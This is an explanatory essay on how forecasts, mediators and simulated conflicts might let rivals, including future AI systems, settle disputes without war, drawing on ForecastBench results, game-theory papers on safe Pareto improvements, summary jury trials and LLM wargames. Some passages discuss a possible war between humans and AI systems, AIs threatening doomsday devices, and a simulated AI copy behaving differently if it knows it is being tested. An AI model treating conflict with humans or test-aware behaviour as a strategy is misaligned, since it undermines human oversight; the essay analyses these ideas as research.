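Rivals can learn only part of what they need to know from other people's wars, but a good forecast of a war between them might supply the rest. They could then settle on terms that reflect the forecast. If A and B learned that A would win with probability 0.6 and that each would lose 10 units by fighting, they could give A 60 of the 100 units in dispute instead of going to war.

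For a forecast to replace fighting, it has to be accurate enough to act on, and the forecaster needs facts that both sides may prefer to hide. Both sides must also believe the forecast, and then agree on terms instead of haggling or arming.

### How much belief a deal needs

Neither side has to believe the forecast completely. In the earlier example of mutual optimism, A put its chance of winning at 0.8 and B put its own at 0.6, and they could settle only if the two estimates summed to 1.2 or less. If a forecaster gives A a 0.6 chance and B a 0.4 chance, and each side moves halfway towards the forecast, A's estimate falls to 0.7 and B's to 0.5, which makes a deal just possible. If the prize were worth a thousand times as much and war did the same damage, each side would have to move 99.95 per cent of the way.

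The side that believes the forecast more readily gets worse terms. If A accepts it fully and B ignores it, A will settle for 50 units and B will still insist on 50. They avoid the war, but if the forecast is right, B gets the whole benefit of avoiding it. Each side therefore has a reason to pretend to doubt a forecast it believes.

### AI forecasters against human experts

The usual human benchmark is the "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test of AI systems, compares them with superforecasters using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict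 the future?*, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report, describes a system whose ForecastBench results were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. But *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from May 2026, judged that nobody had yet tested such claims rigorously enough to rule out leaked answers or chance.

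The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* provided stronger evidence in July 2026. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction platforms, which often call for judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024, and that the forecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions.

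Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus largely avoid both problems, because its professional forecasters answer new questions each season and can discuss them. *FutureEval Spring Results* explains the scoring. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the score is

100 × ln(probability from the AI team / probability from the professionals),

so zero means a tie. In the second quarter of 2025 the ten best AI systems, working as a team, averaged −20.03. Roughly speaking, they gave the actual outcome 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. Their average rose to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on 1 December. The remaining gap could easily be chance (p = 0.935), although the four best individual forecasters were still human.

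AI systems now forecast about as well as human experts on questions like these, but the spring questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares, all resolved within months. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can also start from a market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had reliably beaten the price they were given. Parties facing a new kind of war might have no market price to start from.

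### Wars without precedent

Wars are harder to forecast than car sales. Current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will break out, according to *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025). The size of a conflict is also hard to predict. *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025) draws on a database of about a million events and finds that sorting conflicts into types by common background indicators does not help predict their size. A and B would need to estimate the size of a war to know how much they would lose by fighting it.

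Language models can also judge a conflict by where it is. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested two of them on 660 cases from 22 countries. Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in every case from countries with little news coverage. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in the most heavily covered countries, and so missed all five escalations there. A simple statistical model, given eleven measures of recent events but not the country's identity, beat both. The two language models were well behind the best of 2026, so this is weak evidence about current systems.

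*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested newer models on the Middle East war that began in late February 2026, after the models' training had ended. The models received only the news available at each of 11 points in the first days of the war. Their reasoning was more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics among many parties. Their forecasts also shifted over time from rapid containment to a longer conflict. If A and B had relied on such an early forecast and the later one was right, they would have underestimated how damaging a war would be and seen less reason to compromise.

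A successful settlement also prevents anyone from checking the forecast behind it. If A and B divide the prize because a forecaster gave A a 60 per cent chance of winning, nobody will find out whether that figure was right. Forecasters can be tested only on wars that happen, and those may differ from the wars that settlements prevent.

Goldstein argues that the outcome of a war between humans and AI systems would be especially hard to estimate. There is no obvious way to turn a score on an AI benchmark into a chance of victory. The two sides might fight over information and networks instead of territory, and biological weapons that kill people may not harm machines. AI systems could make decisions far faster than people. Researchers also know little about how these systems will pursue their goals, and a system that behaves predictably in tests may use surprising strategies elsewhere.

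But Goldstein accepts that uncertainty is not the same as disagreement. Two sides that know equally little might both put the odds at 50–50 and settle. He expects humans and AI systems to disagree anyway, because they may analyse the same data differently and because some people may assume that machines could never resist them. Bluffing would also be easier when so little is known. He recommends better tests of military capabilities, research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that include these systems.

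His argument is less worrying for two AI systems of similar design, since they might interpret the evidence in much the same way. Rapid improvement would make the problem worse, because any measurement of the systems' strength would soon be out of date.

### One case file, two opinions

Two sides can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, even with no secrets between them. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff had pairs of business students negotiate over a motorcycle accident in which the plaintiff was suing for $100,000. Both students read 27 pages of evidence and predicted what a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, with a reward for a close guess. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and each lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed to settle, the judge's award applied.

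Among pairs who negotiated without further help, the plaintiff's prediction was on average about $22,000 higher than the defendant's, and 35 per cent failed to settle. Both students had the whole file and knew that the other had it too, so private information can't explain these results.

In an earlier experiment with the economist Colin Camerer, published in 1995, the same researchers varied when the students learned which side they were on. When students knew their role before reading the file, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent when they learned it afterwards. The evidence was the same, so knowing their role must have affected how they read it. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to people evaluating information selectively.

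The 1997 experiment also tested a remedy for people who already know which side they are on, as parties to a real dispute usually do. Half of the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating, and only 4 per cent of these pairs failed to settle. The average gap between their predictions fell below $5,000. Telling people about the bias had not worked in earlier research. They expected their opponent to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

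These were students bargaining for course grades, and a government would face far more danger in writing down its weaknesses. Still, the results suggest that A and B should choose the forecaster and agree on the evidence before they see the forecast. Otherwise A may reject a forecaster it had praised once the forecast favours B. The results also suggest that each side should have to describe how it might lose.

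### Why a party may hide what the forecast needs

Much of the evidence about a future war is secret, and the parties have the same reasons to bluff a forecaster or hide weapons from it as they have with each other. The forecaster's information may therefore be false or incomplete.

One remedy is a mediator who hears each side in confidence. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) analyses when this helps. In an example based on the paper's model, with invented numbers, each side is strong with probability 0.4 and otherwise weak, and only that side knows which. A strong side beats a weak one three times in four, equally matched sides are equally likely to win, and war destroys 20 of the 100 units at stake. A strong side therefore expects 0.75 × 80 = 60 from fighting a weak one and 0.5 × 80 = 40 from fighting another strong one. Without knowing which it faces, it expects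 52 from war on average, so it would refuse a standard offer of 50.

Suppose the two sides announce their strength openly, equals split the prize evenly, and a strong side gets 60 units against a weak one. Weak sides would then claim to be strong unless bluffing were risky. To deter bluffing, talks between two sides that both claim to be strong have to end in war five times in six. At that rate, a weak side expects 46 units whether it bluffs or tells the truth. War breaks out in about 13 per cent of disputes, always between two strong sides.

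A mediator can reduce this by proposing terms without revealing what the other side reported. When one side is strong and the other weak, the mediator proposes 60–40 three times in four and an equal split the rest of the time. A strong side offered 50 can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. The two are equally likely with these numbers, so it expects 50 from war and has no reason to refuse. Bluffing is also less rewarding, because a claim of strength no longer guarantees 60 against a weak opponent. Talks between two strong sides now need to collapse only five times in eight, and the overall chance of war falls to 10 per cent.

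Hörner and colleagues find that a mediator who can only make recommendations prevents as many wars in their model as an arbitrator who can enforce terms. But the mediator must sometimes walk away from two strong sides that would both do better to settle, which may be hard when lives are at stake. Both sides must also trust the mediator to keep their secrets. Mediation would stop working if the exact odds were forecast publicly, because a strong side would then know for certain when its opponent was weak.

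### Disclosure with conditions

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton consider agents that have no mediator and act through computer programs that can inspect one another. As an invented example, suppose B has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6, but A could build a defence against it if A knew how it worked. A offers too little if B keeps the weapon secret, and also if B reveals it, because A then builds the defence.

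B's program can instead make disclosure depend on what A's program would do with the information:

1. B's program checks that A's would disclose its own secrets in return and would use B's only to calculate terms.
2. A's program makes the same check on B's.
3. If both checks succeed, the programs exchange the information and work out the odds as they stood before the exchange.
4. The programs commit both sides to a division based on those odds.

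If either check fails, neither side discloses anything.

Each program may wait forever to see what the other will do. Giving each a small probability of acting without checking can break the loop. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, agents with this ability can reach agreements that waste nothing, even though each starts with private information.

A human government could hardly use the method safely, because its officials can't unlearn how a weapon works. An AI system might do the calculation in a sealed copy of itself and delete the copy afterward. But its rival would have to verify that the program it inspected was really in control and that nothing had leaked to another copy. Rivals racing to build more powerful systems may also consider such close inspection too dangerous.

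### From a forecast to terms

Even when A and B agree on the odds, they still have to choose a division that gives A between 50 and 70 units, and each may hold out for a larger share. They could decide before the forecast that each side's share will match its chance of winning. But a side that expects a poor forecast would press for another formula, so they would have to agree on the formula before either could guess what the forecast will be.

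An accurate forecast can even cause a war. In the earlier example of shifting power, A's chance of winning was about to fall from 0.6 to 0.3. If neither side had known this, they could have settled on terms that reflected their current strength. A forecast of the change would give A a reason to attack while it was still ahead. Post-AI parties whose relative strength may change quickly would therefore need a way to make long-term promises binding before they forecast too far ahead together.

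### The Mont Fleur scenarios

South Africans tried a looser kind of shared forecasting during their transition from white rule. Twenty-two people met for a series of workshops in 1991 and 1992 at Mont Fleur, a conference centre near Stellenbosch. They included politicians from the ANC and other organisations, business people and academics. Adam Kahane, a scenario planner from Shell, led the discussions. The group began with about thirty stories of what might happen over the next ten years and reduced them to four.

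In "Ostrich", the white government refused to face reality and avoided a genuine settlement. In "Lame Duck", the transition dragged on under a government too constrained to act. In "Icarus", a popular new government spent more than the country could afford until the economy crashed. In "Flight of the Flamingos", named after birds that take off slowly and together, a representative government chose sustainable policies and growth gradually reached everyone. The team published the scenarios as a newspaper supplement in July 1992 and presented them to political, business and civic groups.

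The Mont Fleur team attached no probabilities to its stories and did not forecast who would win a civil war. Mont Fleur also can't explain why the main parties began negotiating, since the government had legalised the ANC more than a year before the workshops began. It is easier to argue that it influenced economic policy. One participant, Trevor Manuel, became finance minister, and another, Tito Mboweni, became governor of the central bank. Manuel later said that a good deal of the government's cautious economic programme of 1996 went back to Mont Fleur, though not in a straight line.

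His recollection is good evidence that the scenarios stayed with him but weaker evidence that they changed the policy, because investors, lenders and the collapse of the Soviet bloc were pushing the ANC in the same direction. The workshops do show that people with very different politics could agree on how their country might fail before they agreed on how to govern it.

### Can a forecast make a conflict ripe?

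Ripeness depends on what leaders perceive, so in principle a forecast could produce it before a war. South Africa's leaders did foresee a catastrophe, but years of strikes, sanctions and killing had made it easy to imagine.

Yugoslavia's leaders had a warning too. In October 1990, in the estimate *Yugoslavia Transformed*, American intelligence agencies predicted that the country would stop functioning as a federal state within a year and probably break up within two, with bitter ethnic violence. They thought full-scale war between the republics unlikely, but were right about much of the rest. The *New York Times* reported the forecast that November, some seven months before the fighting began, but it did not lead the republics to settle.

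Leaders who believe a forecast of disaster for their country may still not see themselves as deadlocked. Serbian and Croatian leaders each hoped to gain from Yugoslavia's collapse, and a leader who expects others to suffer most of the harm may accept a great deal of it. To make a conflict ripe, a forecast would have to convince each leadership that escalation would fail and that its own position would suffer.

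Leaders would also need to think the other side was ready to look for a solution. A forecast that A commissions alone does little to show this, because A won't know whether B believes it. If A and B produce the forecast together, each can see the other accept unwelcome evidence, which is some sign of willingness to compromise.

Their followers may be harder to convince. After a long war, a leader can point to the dead and say that victory was impossible, but a leader who gives up a province or a holy city because of a forecast has to justify the loss to people who haven't been through that war.

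## Accepting the result of a simulated conflict

Even if A and B share a forecast of a war, they still have to agree on terms. A simulated conflict can settle the dispute while they still disagree. They bargain as usual, but commit beforehand to run a model of the war if the talks fail and to divide the prize according to its result.

### A lottery in place of a war

In the original example, fighting is worth 50 units to A and 30 to B. A lottery that gives all 100 units to A with probability 0.6, and to B otherwise, is worth 60 to A and 40 to B on average. Each side has the same chance of winning as in the war but keeps the 10 units it would have lost by fighting. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) uses such a lottery as its example of how two parties about to fight over territory could both do better. *Individually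 incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) adds that both sides have to know the odds.

A simulation can work even if the two sides disagree about the odds. In the earlier example of mutual optimism, A put its chance of winning at 0.8 and B put its own at 0.6, so no division satisfied both. A would also turn down a lottery that gave it a fixed 0.6 chance of winning. But if each side expects the simulation to go as the real war would, A expects 80 units from it instead of 70 from fighting, and B expects 60 instead of 50. Both therefore prefer the simulation, although at least one of them must be wrong about its chances. They have to sign the agreement before they see the odds, because A may walk away once it learns that its simulated chance is only 0.6.

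Each side also has to trust the model, though not completely. If A believes it would win a real war with probability 0.8 but thinks the simulator underrates its weapons and will give it only a 0.65 chance, it expects 65 units from the simulation and prefers to fight. A can tolerate a bias of up to 10 percentage points, because it would lose 10 units by going to war. As with a forecast, higher stakes would leave less room for error.

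### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Parties can find it hard to agree on one when they disagree about what would happen without a deal. If each side expects the other to back down, both may see a 60–40 split as a loss.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for changes that avoid this problem. They imagine people who send representatives to negotiate for them, normally with instructions to do the best they can. The people could instead agree to rule out some of the representatives' options, or to have the representatives value the outcomes differently. Such a change is a safe Pareto improvement if it cannot leave any of the people worse off, so nobody has to estimate how the representatives would have behaved.

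The Center on Long-Term Risk gives two main examples, simulated conflict and the "surrogate goal". In the second, an AI designs its successor to care about something new, such as preventing a harmless event, slightly more than about its real goal. Anyone trying to extort concessions from the successor would then threaten to cause the harmless event. The successor would give in as often as it would have otherwise, but carrying out the threat would do much less damage.

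### What each side commits to

DiGiovanni and colleagues work out a procedure for parties that act through computer programs and can read each other's code. Each side's program contains its ordinary bargaining strategy and a proposal for what to do if the two strategies clash. It then takes these steps:

1. It checks whether the other side's program is also willing to renegotiate. If not, it follows its ordinary strategy.
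2. It works out what would happen if both sides followed their ordinary strategies.
3. If the result would be wasteful, such as a war, it compares the two proposals for replacing it.
4. If the proposals match, it carries out its part. If they don't, it follows its ordinary strategy.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence over those values, while the other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Under the procedure, both keep their demands, but each also proposes that if they can't agree, they will both try to seize control without using doomsday devices. That conflict would be far less destructive. If they both proposed a simulated war instead, they could avoid the real fight as well.

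Each side has to check that the program it reads is really in control and will honour the replacement. It also has to verify how that program would have acted without an offer to renegotiate, because otherwise it might suspect that the rival raised its demands in response to the offer. Two programs might be able to do this, but a government can't inspect what another government would have demanded in different circumstances.

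DiGiovanni and colleagues show that a side has no reason to refuse to renegotiate if it is certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to do so. It does better than it otherwise would if the proposals match, and the outcome is unchanged if they don't.

### When the parties want different simulations

The proposals may well differ. Macé and colleagues give an example in which one side will accept only a lottery based on its chance of winning the war, while its rival will accept only even odds. Two sides could also disagree about whose model to run, how to rate a new weapon or whether to assume that allies will join. They would then be bargaining over the simulation instead of the prize, and could still go to war.

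DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, which they illustrate with two AI assistants arranging a meeting between their clients, whom we can call Alice and Bob. The first slot is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, the second is worth 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants disagree, there is no meeting and both clients get nothing. Suppose each assistant insists on its own client's favourite slot. Each can also list several replacements it would accept, rather than just one, and can change the list depending on what the other would accept. Alice's assistant can safely list the third slot, because it gives Bob no more than he would get by accepting Alice's favourite, so he gains nothing by holding out for it. If Bob's assistant does the same, they meet in the third slot at worst.

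In general, no party does worse than it would under the efficient agreement it likes least. An agreement is efficient if no party could gain without another losing. Macé and colleagues apply this result to mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, they will avoid annihilation. The result assumes that the parties choose their commitments independently, that everyone can see the commitments are genuine, and that neither side expects the other to bargain harder because of the added fallback.

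This guarantee doesn't help A and B in an ordinary war. The efficient division that A likes least gives it nothing, whereas war gives it 50. Even within the settlement range, each party's worst division gives it only what it would expect from fighting, which is 50 for A and 30 for B. The guarantee rules out only conflicts that are worse for a party than giving in completely. If a war would leave each side at −40, the guarantee would raise both to at least 0. That would be very valuable to post-AI parties whose weapons could destroy everything they were fighting over. But A and B would still have to agree on the 60–40 lottery themselves.

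The Center on Long-Term Risk also now thinks that the procedure needs reworking. Any rival with the right kind of program gets the fallback, however hard it bargains, so it risks little by bargaining harder. Offering the fallback only to rivals that don't bargain harder seems a natural remedy, but the Center has yet to confirm formally that this works.

### Whether a cheaper conflict invites higher demands

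A side that no longer fears war may demand more, just as people with fire insurance may take less care with candles. Suppose A would normally demand 60 units but asks for 75 because it expects B to accept a simulated war. If B has agreed to this, the worst that can happen is a simulation. If B hasn't, a real war follows, because B would concede only 70 units.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two conditions that might prevent this. Under "participation independence", A demands the same amount as it would if B had not taken part in the scheme, so B loses nothing by joining. Under "foreknowledge independence", A demands the same amount as it would if it had known in advance that B would not take part. A could meet the first condition but not the second if it expects B to join and fixes its demand at 75 whatever B does, but would have asked for 60 had it known that B would stay out. If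 B then stays out and refuses to give 75, the prospect of a simulation will have caused a real war.

The centre considers it an open question whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. Participation independence may be enough to persuade B to join. But if only some parties adopt simulated conflict, foreknowledge independence, the stronger condition, protects those that don't and protects A from wars with them.

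A different remedy is to keep failure painful enough that nobody gains by being bolder. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, propose "token games", in which two sides secretly write down their moves, reveal them together and then act as they have agreed to for that combination. The moves mean nothing apart from this promise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on the game of chicken:

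| Moves | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

The token game moves every payoff halfway towards 5. If the other side swerves, a player who dares used to get 2 more than by swerving and now gets 1 more. If the other side dares, a player who dares used to get 10 less than by swerving and now gets 5 less. In both games, daring is better than swerving only if the chance that the other side will dare is below one in six. Everyone does at least as well as before, and no one has a new reason to take risks.

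The improvement in this example comes from an extra option that one player would never choose for itself. The option would raise the total payoff to 8, so the other player compensates that player for using it. Some danger remains, because when both write "dare", they draw lots, and a real collision follows five times in twelve.

A and B could replace the real conflict with a payment to an outside investor. For example, they could promise the investor 20 units if their talks fail and they have to use the simulation. Failure would then cost each of them 10 units, as a war would, but without destroying anything. They would sell this promise before the talks and split the proceeds. If the investor thought the talks had a one in four chance of failing, it would pay up to 5 units, and A and B would each receive up to 2.5 whether or not the talks failed.

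Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that the investor profits when the talks fail, so it must not be able to influence the outcome. The price should also stay secret until afterwards, so that it doesn't change what A and B expect of each other. Post-AI parties dividing everything within reach might not find an outsider to pay. Two separate pairs of rivals could swap claims instead.

Payments make safe improvements much more common. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on randomly generated games, and token games with payments did especially well. But payments also made it harder to choose among the possible improvements, because the players could shift the gains from one to the other.

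### Secrets that the model needs

In an online discussion about whether advanced AI systems would go to war, one participant suggested that two AIs could agree to simulate the war, or fight a real one in 1 per cent of the universe, and commit to accept the result. The other participant doubted this because if the AIs know so little about each other that they would sometimes fight instead of bargaining, they might also fight instead of agreeing to exchange information and then bargain. He called this a hunch and suggested testing it with a formal model.

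The objection doesn't apply to every case of ignorance. A and B can both be overconfident and still prefer a simulation to a war, as the example with estimates of 0.8 and 0.6 shows. The objection is stronger when one side's advantage depends on a secret.

A participant in another online discussion built a small game around such a secret. Alice will beat Bob unless he knows of a flaw in her defences, and there is an even chance that he does. The loser of a war gives the winner 20 units, but the winner loses 2 units in the fighting. If Bob knows of no flaw, Alice gets 20 units from an honest simulation. If he does, the two sides are evenly matched and she gets nothing on average. Accepting the simulation is therefore worth an average of 10 units to her. But Bob's offer gives her time to prepare. She can use 3 units to find and fix any flaw, refuse the simulation and win the war, which leaves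 her with 15. Bob therefore can't safely make the offer every time, and in every stable outcome of this game the two sides sometimes fight.

The game depends on Alice being free to refuse after she has heard the offer. If both sides had signed years earlier, before Bob found the flaw, she would have to accept the result. A trusted mediator or sealed programs could also keep the flaw secret, as long as the simulation doesn't reveal it, which may be difficult because the loser will want to know why they lost. Bob can use the flaw only once, so if he wins by revealing it, he will have nothing left to threaten Alice with if she breaks her promise.

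### When the loser refuses to comply

If a lottery decides who gets the whole prize, the loser has a strong reason to break the agreement. If A loses, it gets nothing, but it can still start a war worth 50 units to it. If B loses, it can still start a war worth 30 units to it.

Lower stakes would make the result easier to enforce. Suppose A gets 70 units if it wins the simulation and 50 if it loses. Both results lie in the settlement range, so neither side would gain by fighting afterwards. On average, A gets 62 and B gets 38. But if both sides are too optimistic to agree on any division, there is no settlement range, and every result will leave at least one side preferring war unless the simulation changes that side's mind. A simulation is therefore hardest to enforce when it could add most to ordinary bargaining.

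Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2025 paper concentrates on promises that outsiders can check from the parties' actions, without understanding how they think. A court could enforce such a promise, or a party might keep it to protect its reputation. Post-AI parties may have no court above them. They could try to hand control of the disputed resources to an AI system built to carry out the result, but both parties would have to trust that system before the contest began.

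The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions two historical precedents, single combat and counting coup, but warns that both differ from simulated conflict in important ways. In single combat, champions fight in place of their armies. In the biblical story of David and Goliath, Goliath proposes that the loser's people become the winner's servants. When David kills him, the Philistines run away instead, and the Israelites chase them.

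The Greek historian Herodotus describes a contest between Sparta and Argos in the sixth century BC. Each city chose 300 men to fight for a disputed territory while the main armies went home. By nightfall two Argives and one Spartan were still alive. The Argives went home to report that they had won, but the Spartan stayed on the field and stripped the enemy dead. Argos claimed victory because it had more survivors, and Sparta because its man had not left. The armies then fought a full battle, which Sparta won. The story may be exaggerated, but it shows how a limited contest can fail to settle a dispute when the sides haven't agreed on what counts as winning.

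Counting coup was a practice of the Plains peoples of North America in which a warrior won honour by touching an enemy with his hand or a stick and getting away. This could earn him more prestige than killing. The practice shows that people can value proof of courage that leaves the enemy alive. But it took place during real raids, in which people also died, and it ranked individual warriors without deciding who would control land or horses.

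### Summary jury trials

The losers of a painless contest may not believe its result. Losers who are already bound by the result don't have to believe it, but they will comply more readily if they do. American courts have tried binding and non-binding versions of one kind of simulated conflict, the summary jury trial. Lawyers present a shortened version of their case to a real jury, often without live witnesses, and the jury gives a verdict. Thomas Lambros, a federal judge in Ohio, developed the procedure in the early 1980s. In his version the verdicts were only advisory, and he hoped they would encourage the parties to settle.

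Alfini's *Summary Jury Trials in State and Federal Courts* compares two programmes in Florida during that decade. In the state courts, where participation was voluntary, 33 of 43 cases had settled after the summary trial, four had gone to a full trial and six were still pending. In the federal court, where judges required participation, 29 of 51 had settled, seven had gone to a full trial and 15 were pending. Excluding pending cases, the settlement rates were 89 per cent in the state courts and 81 per cent in the federal court.

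These figures don't show that the mock trials caused the settlements, because Alfini had no comparison group and most American civil cases settle anyway. Over four-fifths of the lawyers in each programme thought their case would probably have gone to trial otherwise, but they were judging a procedure they had just been through. The programmes also differed in more than compulsion, since the federal cases were more complex and the average award was twelve times as large. Croley (2008), in *Summary Jury Trials in Charleston County, South Carolina*, reports that no study had confirmed that the procedure increased settlements, and by then courts rarely used it.

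There is better evidence that a mock trial can change how people see their chances. Lawyers told Alfini about clients who had been unrealistic until they watched one. Seventy-one per cent of the state lawyers called the verdict very influential in reaching a settlement, compared with 51 per cent of the federal lawyers. In one federal case, the defendant had offered $300,000 before the summary trial. The jury found the defendant not liable, the offer fell to $25,000, and the parties settled for $60,000. The summary trial changed the terms, though nobody knows whether a full trial would have ended the same way.

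The procedure also risked exposing a lawyer's strategy before the real trial. In *Strandell v. Jackson County*, a lawyer refused to take part for this reason. The judge held him in contempt, but an appeals court ruled in 1988 that judges could not force unwilling parties to take part. Other lawyers took part but argued tactically. One told his client that the verdict, though favourable, would not help settle the case because his opponent had taken an extreme position and he had felt forced to do the same.

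A binding verdict removes the reason to save the best arguments for later. In Charleston the procedure is voluntary, but those who choose it must accept the verdict and can't appeal. Croley found that lawyers for both plaintiffs and defendants supported it and that no case had needed a regular judge to step in. Litigants can also limit their risk by agreeing on a minimum and maximum payment before the verdict, much as A and B could limit the result to between 50 and 70 units. Prescott and Spier study these and other agreements in New York's summary jury programme that change the award or the procedure and leave the rest to the jury.

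Charleston's system mostly handles claims too small to justify the cost of a full trial, and a court can enforce the result. It is also an unusually good model of a real trial because its jurors come from the same pool as those in other trials, whereas rivals planning a simulated war have no way to sample the real one.

### Language models in wargames

Military planners have long used wargames, in which people make decisions for each side and umpires rule on what happens. Language models can now serve as both players and umpires. If two human governments were to accept the result of such a game, the models playing them would need to act as their leaders would.

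The most direct comparison is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which tested expert human players and language models in a two-move wargame. The experts and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The results depended on which model the researchers used and whether they asked it to simulate a discussion among the players. The models also failed to reflect the players' backgrounds and personal preferences. Those models were much weaker than the best systems of 2026, so their errors are limited evidence of what the newer systems would do.

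More recent work tests only parts of the task. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) compared people's and language models' predictions of how 121 unfamiliar games would turn out. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came closer to the human judgements than ordinary language models did, but was still some way from the theoretically correct answers. The games were not wargames, and newer models have since overtaken o1.

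*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) describes a model trained on 45,000 rulings by expert umpires and reports 89 per cent reliability compared with human umpires. If this means that model and umpire agreed on 89 per cent of rulings, and disagreements were independent, they would agree on every ruling in a 20-ruling game only about one time in ten. A single disputed ruling could lead the loser to reject the result. But human umpires also disagree with each other, and a model and an umpire who agree could both be wrong about a real war.

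In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another over more than 300 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from options ranging from surrender to nuclear war. A tournament between models can show how they handle a crisis, but not whether human leaders would do the same.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether the language of a prompt changes a model's decision. The model advises a fictional country that is the only one with nuclear weapons. The researchers fix nine rounds of escalation in advance, ask for a decision in the tenth and last, and change only the language of the prompt. Their title suggests asking in Japanese to avoid a recommendation to launch. If the language of the prompt can change the decision, two governments that speak different languages will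 also have to agree on which language to use before they can agree on a simulation.

Rival AI systems could avoid some of these problems, because a simulation could run copies of the systems instead of imitations of human leaders. The simulation would still need an accurate model of weapons, factories and everything else that affects a war. And if a copy could tell that it was in a simulation, it might take risks that the original would avoid in a real war.

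## Agreeing before anyone knows who will be strong

The loser of a simulated war knows exactly what it would gain by breaking the agreement, so A and B might find it easier to settle before either can tell which will be weaker.

### What a veil hides

Philosophers and economists have used this kind of ignorance to work out which rules are fair. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi argued that if self-interested people had to choose a distribution of income without knowing which share would be theirs, they would choose the one with the highest average utility, a measure of how much people value what they get. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone, then allow inequalities only if these left the worst-off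 as well off as possible, a requirement he called the difference principle.

Harsanyi and Rawls reach different principles because Harsanyi's chooser assumes an equal chance of being anyone, while Rawls's has no basis for assigning odds. Harsanyi's chooser therefore picks the principles with the highest average utility, and Rawls's picks those that make the worst position as good as possible. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* attributes Rawls's result to pessimism and a dislike of both risk and unknown odds.

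Suppose one system gives 90 units to one group and 10 to another, while a second system gives 45 to each because sharing wastes some of the total. Rawls's rule favours the second system. Harsanyi's rule favours the first if value rises in proportion to resources, since the average is 50 rather than 45. But if value rises with the square root of resources, the first system averages 6.32 and the second 6.71, so both rules favour the second.

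Real negotiators know who they are, but in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that people can still be fairly impartial about general rules that will last a long time, because nobody can tell whether a given rule will help or hurt them in later disputes. Buchanan later called this a veil of uncertainty. The amount of uncertainty depends on the rule, since a voter can predict how next year's tax bill will affect her but not how a constitution will over forty years.

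Rawls's veil also hides people's religious and political convictions, as *Conflicting demands on a modern healthcare service* points out. Post-AI parties will already know their values and will, at best, be uncertain about who will hold power. The Polish nobles of 1573 were in a similar position, since they knew their own faith but not their next king's.

Behind a veil that hides who will be stronger, each side has a reason to protect the loser, because it may be the loser, but no reason to care about what the other side values. A deep ecologist who fears losing would want a guarantee for ecosystems, and would offer animal welfarists a guarantee only in exchange for it. A veil that hid people's own values would go further, because someone who might turn out to be either an ecologist or a welfarist would want terms that suited both.

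### What uncertainty adds to a bargain

Suppose A and B each have an even chance of taking all 100 units, and the contest itself does no harm and uses up no resources. If each side values its units at the square root of their number, winning is worth 10 and the gamble is worth 5 on average. An equal split gives each side 50 units for certain, which is worth √50, or about 7.07. Both do better by sharing, even though there is no destructive war to avoid.

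If agents value resources in proportion to their amount, as Tomasik's paperclip and staple agents would, a sure 50 units is worth the same to them as an even chance of 100 or nothing. They then gain from agreeing early only if it avoids a conflict that would waste resources or lets sides with different priorities trade.

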